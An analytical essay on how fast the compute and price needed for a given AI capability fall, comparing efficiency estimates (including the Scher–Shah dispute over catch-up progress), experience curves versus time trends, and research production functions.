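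Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their dataset. But one of them later conceded in a piece for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating" one.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 paper, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues. But the threefold figure is for running models, not training them, so its agreement with the other two can't confirm a training estimate.

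Hernandez and Brown's image-recognition result is better evidence because they retrained the models themselves. Another check that avoids the equation is to compare older and newer models trained with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Epoch AI infers from this that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. Neither result would make sense if methods were improving by only 10% a year.

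### Estimates from many benchmarks

Customers don't pay for low loss on Wikipedia articles. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency with benchmark scores instead, which also capture some of the gains from post-training. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right, so the paper combines 38 of them, and 179 models, on a single scale:

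score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The next step relates capability to training compute:

C_m = k · ln(F_m) + b

F_m is the model's training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

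Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated yearly fall. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold fall. Across the three generations, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50. Other methods in the same paper give quite different answers.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute (factor) | Range |
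|---|---|---|
| k from Llama models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Single regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Developers who used more compute also tended to use newer methods, so estimating k from all models attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the two effects in the regression. The sixfold estimate avoids this problem but is based on only 12 models.

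Direct comparison can make differences between developers look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month's progress, training efficiency would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, per year. It is much more likely that xAI used its compute inefficiently.

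### The dispute over catch-up progress

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks direct comparison is still the best way to measure catch-up progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models, on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

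| Index score reached | Yearly fall in compute (factor) | Models on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 |
| 15 | 11 | 6 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 210 | 7 |
| 30 | 17 | 5 |
| 35 | 26 | 5 |
| 40 | 17 | 6 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 6 |

The median slope, which also includes three higher levels with only two models each, is a factor of 16 per year. Scher also calculated an average using the logarithms, weighting each level by his own judgement and giving the three highest levels no weight. He got a factor of 57 per year, which he rounds to 60.

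That average depends heavily on the capability level of 45. Without that level, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the factor would fall from 57 to about 25. The trend line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, but about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold that week, though he found that the slope was still extremely steep without Grok 3.

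The data also lack weaker, cheaper models from before 2023, so GPT-4, which scored 21.5, counts as the first model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Part of the measured fall in cost at these lower levels is therefore the difference in cost between GPT-4 and a smaller model that would have been good enough at the time.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate the trend, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate. An early version of the analysis showed a 200-fold fall per year, mainly because Epoch's database had the wrong compute for two models.

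As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 46-fold reduction a year. But its answers used about seven times as many tokens. On his preferred prices, running it through the index cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model, an increase of about the same factor as the reduction in training compute.

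Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, raised several objections in the comments. He first argued that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that he had been wrong, but thought the fall in the average was still large for dropping two models.

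Shah also argued that the method could not be reliable because its answers ranged from 1.15 to over 19,000, depending on the score level and which models were included. Scher replied that the spread made him unsure of the exact rate, but that most of the results were still well above the threefold rate he had previously believed. Scher's reply seems right, though the problems with starting points and compute estimates mostly push the figures up, so the spread is not just random noise around the true rate.

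Their biggest disagreement was about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for a capability's total cost, but that reasoning models get some of their ability from extra compute each time someone uses them. Scher counts reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress. He also thinks running costs matter little for the dangerous uses that concern him most, because one successful use would still be cheap. Shah's point matters much more for a company that will run a model millions of times, as the two Qwen models show.

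Shah thought that developers' tuning of newer models to benchmarks would inflate the estimate too, as it may inflate the measured fall in prices. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues looked for evidence of tuning by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their publicity with benchmarks they don't. Models seemed more capable on the reported ones, by about two and a half months of frontier progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

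By the end of the exchange, Scher and Shah had similar views. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress, and both forecast the least compute that would achieve a score of 65 on the index a year after DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, with an interval from about 4-fold to 63-fold. With the invented chip from earlier, a training run costing $5.2 million would cost about $260,000 a year later on Scher's forecast and $410,000 on Shah's. Shah expected this measure to overstate the true rate of catch-up progress.

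The reviewer at Epoch AI who co-wrote the 2024 paper has also raised his estimate, from roughly threefold a year to about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The new estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate did not.

### The cost of retraining GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, puts the cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week at $8 per chip per hour. In July 2024 he reproduced the model on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips in 24 hours for $672, according to the title of his account, which appears in Gwern's *‘experience curve’ directory*.

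Karpathy later released nanochat, a small program for training a complete chatbot, which he introduced as the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy. It has a public leaderboard for the time needed to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. (The NanoGPT speedrun is a separate contest with a smaller model.)

| Date | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 5,376 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 8 H100 | 192 | $672 |
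| January 2026 | 8 H100 | 24 | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 | about 16 | $48 |

From 2019 to January 2026 the cost fell nearly 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The split between hardware and software is clearest after July 2024, because the later runs used the same kind of machine. By January 2026 the price of hiring it had fallen only from $28 to $24 an hour, while the training time had fallen from 24 hours to about three. Software therefore accounts for over 90% of the fall in cost on a logarithmic scale, and improved by nearly a factor of 4 per year. These figures are approximate because Karpathy didn't judge the two runs by the same test. Some of the gain also came from getting more operations per second out of each chip, which raises u in Epoch's formula without reducing the compute needed.

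The 64-fold fall between 2019 and 2024 is harder to divide between hardware and software. If hardware had followed Epoch's trend of doubling every 2.5 years, it would account for a factor of about 4.5, leaving a factor of 14 for software, or only 1.6 per year. Software's contribution may be even smaller, because the trend covers graphics chips of all kinds, and the H100, which is designed for AI, may have outpaced it.

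GPT-2's training cost has fallen much more slowly than the recent estimates suggest, partly because it is a very small model by current standards. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, and *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that progress for small models has been far slower than researchers had thought. The decline was also slower because few people had a commercial reason to make GPT-2 cheaper after better models appeared. Its record is good evidence that training costs keep falling for years, but it can't reliably predict how fast the cost of training a model as good as last year's best will fall.

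### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

The 16- and 60-fold estimates are for catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a capability that nobody has reached yet, and it is harder to measure. Measuring it directly would require training an enormous model with old methods to see how much compute it takes to match a new one. Scher notes that researchers instead train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

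A later developer knows that the capability is possible and may be able to use methods that the first developer published or that its employees talked about. The first model to reach a score has also often been trained with more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 probably was, so a later model can easily reach the same score with less.

Later developers can also use the first model to write training data or help with their research, or copy its outputs through distillation. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to measure how capability depended on the compute in a model's own training run. Scher kept them because anyone catching up will normally be able to use existing models. That makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, but it isn't clear how much the choice affects the estimate. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models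 back in, their estimate fell from sixfold to fivefold a year, but developers often don't disclose whether they have used distillation.

In individual cases, distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, and needed only 3% as much compute to train. Estimates of training efficiency include that 3% but not the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT.

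## Does the cost fall with accumulated effort, or merely with time?

AI has become cheaper while developers have trained larger models, bought more chips and hired more researchers, but the data on AI cannot show whether this effort brought the cost down. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that depends only on effort follows the same path as a cost that depends only on the date. The best evidence from outside AI, on American factories in the Second World War, suggests that effort and time mattered about equally. There seems to be no comparable test for AI.

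### Why steady growth hides the cause

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit this observation to a 1979 paper by Sahal. The derivation is short. Let experience x grow at a rate g and cost c fall at a rate m, both continuously compounded:

x(t) = x(0) · e^(gt)

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−mt)

Solving the equation for experience gives t = ln(x/x(0))/g. Substituting this into the equation for cost gives

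c = c(0) · (x/x(0))^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent b equal to m/g. The derivation doesn't assume that experience affects cost. If AI got cheaper only because chips did, while developers happened to use five times as much compute each year, a plot of AI's cost against cumulative compute would still be a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The identity holds closely for solar panels. In the 41 years of data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative output grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and the price fell at a rate of 0.121. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an exponent of 0.38, or a learning rate of 23%. They also got 0.38 when they estimated the exponent directly, by comparing each year's change in price with that year's change in cumulative output.

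The exponent is a ratio, so it can be large simply because experience grew slowly. The same dataset has 78 years of figures for milk, with a measure of performance in place of cost. Performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by only 0.7%. The fitted exponent is 2.59, which means a learning rate of 83%. Lafond and colleagues attribute milk's large exponent to its slow growth in output, so it is weak evidence that dairy farmers learn far faster than makers of solar panels.

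### Forecasting contests in other industries

Nagy and colleagues tested which of the two laws predicts better, using 62 products. According to Pueyo's *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Wright's law and a time trend both beat several alternatives, and Wright's law did marginally better than the time trend. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a summary that describes the time trend as "not far behind".

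Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 products, including transistors, memory chips, polystyrene and beer. They extended a method for time trends that Farmer and Lafond had developed in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). For each product, they chose a date in the past, fitted both laws to the six years of data before it, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

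Wright's law forecast only slightly better than the time trend, even though it had the advantage of using the actual later output, while the time trend used only the calendar. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one forecast missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The two laws perform so similarly because adding up output smooths it. A bad year for sales makes a big difference to that year's output but very little to the total ever produced. In the figures for beer, the yearly growth rate of output had a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this smoothing:

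σₓ² ≈ σ_q² · tanh(g/2)

Here σ_q is the volatility of growth in output, σₓ the volatility of growth in cumulative output, and g the average growth rate. If output grows by 10% a year, growth in cumulative output fluctuates only about a fifth as much as growth in output. Experience then accumulates so steadily that its effect is hard to distinguish from that of time.

A 2008 study by Alberth found that experience curves predicted costs far better than a time trend did. But Magee and colleagues found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, which they measured by patents per year, had not grown exponentially. Lafond and colleagues cite both results but side with the view that the two methods predict about equally well. They also stress that a correlation between cost and cumulative output doesn't establish that output lowers cost.

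### War production as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of effort from that of time, researchers need products whose output changes for reasons largely unrelated to their cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found hundreds of such products in American war production.

Ordinary sales figures can mislead, because a product that gets cheaper for any reason will sell more, and its maker will appear to have learned from the extra output. During the war, however, the armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, largely regardless of price. Output also rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not simply grow in step with time. The correlation between experience and time was between 59% and 86% in the wartime data, compared with over 90% in an earlier study of the chemical industry.

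Ford started making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling more or less continuously. At the B-17 plant, productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer conclude that this pattern does not hold generally across their data.

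They assembled three datasets. One has 152 monthly series on the labour used per aircraft, ship or vehicle. Another gives the full cost of more than 500 military products at two dates each. The last consists of price indices for War Department contracts. Their main equation was

Δ log(cost) = α + β · Δ log(experience) + error

where Δ means the change between two dates. α is the monthly change in cost that occurs whatever the output, and β is the effect of experience. The table converts their estimates of β into learning rates, with and without the time trend α in the equation.

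| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Cost of military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| War Department contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data studied by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), labour per unit fell by about 6.6% a month, and the time trend accounted for 2.2 percentage points of that. Leaving time out of the equation made the estimated effect of experience too large in all three datasets, and nearly doubled it for military products. The published version of their paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concludes that experience and time contributed "in roughly similar proportions".

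The split is fairly robust for labour but less so for contract prices. When they gave each category of contract its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Different guesses often gave time a larger share, but only implausible assumptions raised it above about 70%.

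In this equation, "time" covers everything that lowers costs independently of a product's own output, including research and improvements borrowed from other industries. Those gains also take effort, though not the effort of making that product. The study had no monthly figures on research for each product, so it could not separate out the effect of research. It does show that making more of something can lower its cost, which the forecasting contests could not establish.

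It is much harder to say whether the even split would apply to AI, where models change design constantly. War factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer warn that this limits what their results imply for products that go through successive designs.

### Production and research

Since much of the effort in AI goes into research, it makes sense to count research separately. Energy economists do this with a two-factor learning curve, which Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) describe in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*. With the signs arranged as in Wright's formula, it is

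C(x, y) = C(0) · (x/x(0))^(−b) · (y/y(0))^(−a)

Here x is cumulative production and y is research spending. The exponent b gives the effect of learning by doing, and a gives the effect of learning by research. Each has its own learning rate.

An ordinary learning curve, fitted to a product that also benefits from research, attributes the effects of both production and research to production. If production grows at a rate g and research at a rate h, the fitted exponent is b + a·h/g instead of b, where b is the exponent for production and a is the exponent for research. Ouassou and colleagues point out that this hardly matters for forecasting while production and research keep growing together. The error becomes very important if they diverge, or if a government is deciding whether to fund factories or laboratories.

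Two-factor curves are still less common than one-factor curves, mainly because data on research spending are scarce. Even with the data, the effects of production and research can be hard to separate, because each often influences the other. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of the chemical industry by Sinclair and colleagues, in which costs tracked production most closely for products that had their own research projects. A company that expects to make a lot of something has more reason to research how to make it cheaply. Production may therefore lower costs by encouraging research, even if nobody learns anything on the factory floor.

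The economist William Nordhaus combined experience with a time trend instead. His equation, as Pueyo gives it, is

c(t) = a · Q(t)^(−λ) · e^(−ht)

where Q is cumulative production, λ the learning exponent, h now the yearly rate of the time trend, and a is a constant. From American data, Nordhaus estimated that h is typically about 1% a year. The lowest wartime estimates are equivalent to about 5% a year, so there is no standard value for the time trend that one could subtract from AI's falling costs.

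### The learning rates that AI's growth implies

No published study seems to fit Wright's law to AI prices using a measured total of past experience. Most studies plot prices against the date, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) does for token prices since 2020. But we can easily work out the result of such a fit from Sahal's equivalence.

For the fall in cost, take the estimate that the price of a fixed capability drops 13-fold a year. For experience, take the compute used to train frontier language models, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The implied exponent is

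b = ln 13 / ln 5 = 2.565 / 1.609 ≈ 1.59

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1.59), or about 67%. Each doubling of training compute goes with a two-thirds cut in price.

The compute for each new frontier model grows fivefold a year, and the cumulative total grows at practically the same rate. At that pace, all the earlier years together add only a quarter to the latest year's amount.

A learning rate of 67% would be extraordinary. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which the vast majority of measured rates lie between 5% and 40%. But the calculated rate depends heavily on how experience is defined, so the 67% figure alone doesn't show that AI developers learn exceptionally fast.

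The number of papers on AI, for instance, doubles about every ten years, a growth rate of 0.069 a year. Dividing the rate of price decline, 2.565 a year, by 0.069 gives an exponent of about 37. Taken literally, doubling the number of papers would cut the price of AI by a factor of about 138 billion. That is the result of the price falling 13-fold a year for the ten years it takes the number of papers to double. As with milk, the exponent is huge because the measure of experience grows slowly.

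The table repeats the calculation with other measures of experience and estimates of the fall in price. The fivefold yearly fall is the low end of the main estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, and the 1.7-fold fall is Zhu's figure for the whole market. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the figure for staff growth at AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT. The figures for training cost and chips come from Epoch AI.

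| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Learning rate if prices fall 13-fold a year | If 5-fold | If 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train frontier models | 5 times | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times | 76% | 59% | 25% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 86% | 70% | 33% |
| Staff at AI laboratories | 2.4 times | 87% | 72% | 34% |
| Papers published | 1.07 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

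Even with the papers excluded, the learning rate ranges from 20% to 87%. Zhu's slow price index, with training compute as the measure of experience, gives the same 20% that Wright found for aircraft, but the match is a coincidence. With the same measure of experience, the 9-fold to 900-fold range in Epoch AI's earlier study of prices would alone give learning rates of 61% to 95%.

Chipmakers would also account for part of the learning. According to Epoch AI, computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If this gain were fully reflected in prices, removing it would reduce the yearly price fall from 13-fold to about 8.7-fold, and the learning rate for training compute from 67% to 61%.

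Adding research as another factor doesn't solve the problem. If training compute grows fivefold and staff 2.4-fold a year, a 13-fold annual fall in prices fits exponents of 1.59 for compute and zero for staff, zero and 2.93, or 0.8 and 1.46. If time and compute shared the fall equally on a logarithmic scale, as in the wartime results, time alone would cut prices 3.6-fold a year and the learning rate for compute would be about 42%. These curves fit equally well as long as the growth rates stay constant.

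Lower prices also attract customers, so tokens served would be an especially misleading measure of experience. Suppose that AI gets cheaper purely with time, and that each 1% fall in price leads people to use 1.5% more of it. In logarithmic terms, the number of tokens served will then grow 1.5 times as fast as the price falls. Fitting Wright's law gives an exponent of 1/1.5, or 0.67, and a learning rate of 37%. That is an ordinary learning rate, even though the example assumes that nobody learned anything from serving customers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a simulation by Thompson that demonstrates the same error.

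A fitted learning rate for AI summarizes two growth rates, and it may forecast well while both continue, but it can't predict what would happen if developers did more or less. Only a change in the growth of compute can distinguish a true learning curve from a time trend. If frontier training compute began to grow only twofold a year, a learning curve with an exponent of 1.59 would eventually slow the fall in price from 13-fold to about threefold a year, while under a time trend prices would still fall 13-fold.

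Growth in AI chip sales may already have slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If chips sold were the experience that lowers prices, prices should have started to fall more slowly. In Epoch AI's earlier study, however, prices fell fastest in the most recent year of data, which ended in March 2025. This is only slight evidence against chips sold as the cause, because prices fall fastest for newly reached capabilities, so the speed of that year's falls may reflect which capabilities were new.

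Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages, which does not fit a simple time trend. A learning curve could produce this slowdown if experience with each capability built up at a constant pace. But to match the quarterly falls that Emberson and Roodman found, 66% for new scores and 32% for two-year-old ones, the curve would need a learning rate of about 96% and a little over a year's worth of experience at the start. Something else probably contributes, such as the premium sellers can charge before rivals catch up.

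### Sixty years of AI progress

Longer histories should help separate the effect of effort from that of time, since effort is less likely to have grown steadily over several decades. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared AI's progress with the computers and people available to produce it, using some data series that go back more than half a century. They found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while available computing capacity doubled about every two.

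They explain this five-to-one ratio with a production function, an equation that economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the yearly output of AI research, K is the stock of computing capacity, and L is the number of people in relevant occupations. A is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when computing capacity rises 1%. If α is 0.2, each doubling of computing capacity raises output by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. Five doublings, which take ten years, double the output even if the number of researchers doesn't grow.

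The value of α comes from economic theory and data on US research organisations, which makes it better evidence than a value chosen to fit the history of AI. In theory, a well-run organisation pays labour and capital in proportion to their contribution to output. These organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, which leaves an exponent of 0.2 for capital.

To measure capabilities rather than papers and patents, Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The index rises when models set new records and when researchers add new tests. It doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers did. One likely reason is that AI research came to use a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that this share was constant, but they acknowledge that it has probably risen. The revenue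 of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

Their equation accounts for 66% to 93% of the variation in the different measures of progress. But most of these measures rise fairly smoothly, and by Sahal's reasoning almost any input that also rose smoothly would fit them well. Some of the data series are also very short, with nine observations for language modelling and 12 for image classification.

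The equation also doesn't settle whether effort or time is responsible. K counts as an input, but Douglas and Verstyuk attribute its growth almost entirely to the falling price of computation, not to rising investment. Computation got cheaper each year whether or not AI developers worked harder. This history could support either a learning curve in chipmaking or a time trend, depending on how one interprets Moore's law. A newer argument, that many gains in algorithms appear only as training compute grows, would favour effort over time.

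### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

For someone who only wants to predict prices, it may not matter which law is right. Lafond and colleagues derived a rule for how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which is nearly the same for both laws when experience grows steadily:

variance of the error ≈ σ² · (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²) · (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the natural logarithm of the cost. τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. σ is the typical size of the yearly changes that the curve does not account for, and ρ measures how much one year's unexplained change carries over into the next. Lafond and colleagues used an average ρ of 0.19 across their products, which makes the fraction containing ρ about 1.37.

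In the final bracket, τ accounts for future surprises, which accumulate over the forecast, and τ²/m accounts for error in the estimated trend, which repeats every year. With 40 years of data, the trend error hardly matters for a two-year forecast. With three yearly changes, about as many as exist for AI prices since 2023, the bracket is 2 + 4/3, or 3.33. The variance is then about 4.6σ², and the standard deviation is about 2.1σ.

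If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, they will fall 169-fold in two years. The width of the interval around that forecast depends on σ, which nobody knows for AI, so the σ values in the table come from other technologies.

| Assumed yearly volatility (σ) | 95% interval for the change in price over two years |
|---|---|
| 0.23, as for transistors | 66-fold to 435-fold fall |
| 0.38, as for DRAM memory chips | 34-fold to 829-fold fall |
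| 1.28, half of AI's yearly logarithmic fall | rise of about a quarter to 36,000-fold fall |

The last row may be the most realistic. Technologies that improve fast also tend to improve erratically, and for transistors and hard disks σ was about half the average yearly fall in cost, on a logarithmic scale. If the same is true of AI, we can't rule out from three years of data that prices will be higher in two years than they are today. These intervals are slightly too wide because the rule assumes long horizons and long records, and the full formula makes them about 9% narrower on a logarithmic scale.

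Collecting prices every quarter instead of every year would improve the estimate of σ, but only more years of data would improve the estimate of the trend. With 12 quarterly changes and a forecast eight quarters ahead, the bracket becomes 8 + 64/12, or 13.3. If quarterly surprises are independent, they have a quarter of the yearly variance, so the total is the same as with yearly data.

Forecasting prices with Wright's law instead of a time trend adds another uncertainty, because it requires first forecasting how much experience developers will accumulate, measured here by training compute. With the exponent of 1.59, if training compute grew threefold a year instead of fivefold, prices would fall about 33-fold in two years instead of 169-fold.

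The error rule also assumes that the underlying trend will last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a structural break in token prices in May 2024 and sharply different price paths for flagship, mid-range and economy models. The price per million tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, an average of less than fourfold a year. These are prices per token, not for a fixed capability, but they show how much an average can depend on the years and models chosen.

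Even much longer cost records can mislead forecasters. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found that the cost of building coal plants in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Pollution controls were at least part of the reason for the rise. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1970 would have got the direction wrong despite having nearly 70 years of data.

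The price of coal has fluctuated for more than a century without any lasting trend. Plants once reduced their fuel costs by burning coal more efficiently, but their average efficiency then stayed at 32–34% for about 50 years. McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal sets a minimum cost for coal-fired electricity, however cheap the plants become.

The cost of AI could reach a similar floor if any part of it stops falling. Ouassou and colleagues give a formula for a product in which only some components get cheaper. In a hypothetical case where 95% of the cost of an AI answer falls 13-fold a year and the other 5% stays the same, the total would fall about eightfold in the first year. Over two years it would fall about 18-fold, compared with 169-fold if all of it fell 13-fold a year, and it could never fall more than 20-fold.

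## How much does each further round of research effort buy?

Each doubling of cumulative research on AI software has probably made that software roughly twice as efficient, though the estimates are poor and range from well below that to several times above it. Research is still a more plausible measure of experience in AI than units of output, because developers replace each model long before they could perfect making it.

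### From research effort to a learning curve

Economists describe how research turns into progress with a research production function. The usual form goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Without the constant that sets its units, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's ideas when they work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If β is 1, each time efficiency doubles, a team of constant size improves it at half the previous percentage rate.

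To turn this into a learning curve, collect the terms in A on one side and add up over time:

A^β = A(0)^β + β · S

S is the running total of E^λ since the starting date. If doubling efficiency halves the compute needed for a fixed capability, the cost of that capability is proportional to 1/A, and therefore to

(B + S)^(−1/β)

where B is A(0)^β/β. This has the same form as the Stanford Research Institute's version of Wright's law, in which B stood for the experience a maker brings from earlier work. Once S is much larger than B, A is proportional to S^(1/β), and cost follows an ordinary learning curve with accumulated research in place of aircraft.

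S adds up E^λ rather than E, so it isn't quite the same as total effort. If effort grows by a steady percentage each year, S rises as total effort to the power λ. Efficiency then rises as total effort to the power λ/β, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−λ/β).

| λ/β | Gain in efficiency when total effort doubles | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.25 times | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 29% |
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
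| 2 | 4 times | 75% |

The formula breaks down if β is zero, which means ideas never get harder to find. Each hour of effort then cuts the cost by the same percentage, however many hours came before it, whereas on a learning curve each such cut requires doubling the total past effort.

Whether λ/β is above 1 matters when AI systems do the research themselves. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of AI software makes it possible to run about twice as many automated researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time if λ is larger than β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If β is 2 instead, each doubling takes twice as long, and the growth rate falls toward zero. When people do the research, λ/β has no such threshold. Efficiency grows λ/β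 times as fast as effort, and if the number of researchers stops growing, progress slows whenever β is above zero.

### Estimates of the return

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) give the best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find. They calculated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, counting researchers as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. But transistor density doubled about 21 times in those years, while yearly research effort doubled only about four times. That makes λ/β about 5, a high return, even though each researcher contributed an 18th as much to the growth rate as before. For the American economy as a whole, they found that λ/β was only about a third.

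In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied the same equation to software. Their central estimates were above 1 for some kinds of program and below 1 for others. For the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteers keep a public log of the changes they test, the estimate was slightly below 1. Most other programs have no such log, so the researchers had to use stand-ins for effort, such as publication counts, which makes those estimates very uncertain.

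Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. They started from Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months for training compute and an informal estimate of 3.6 months for the cost of running a model. They settled on six months for both, a fourfold efficiency gain each year, and concluded that efficiency has probably been growing faster than the research workforce.

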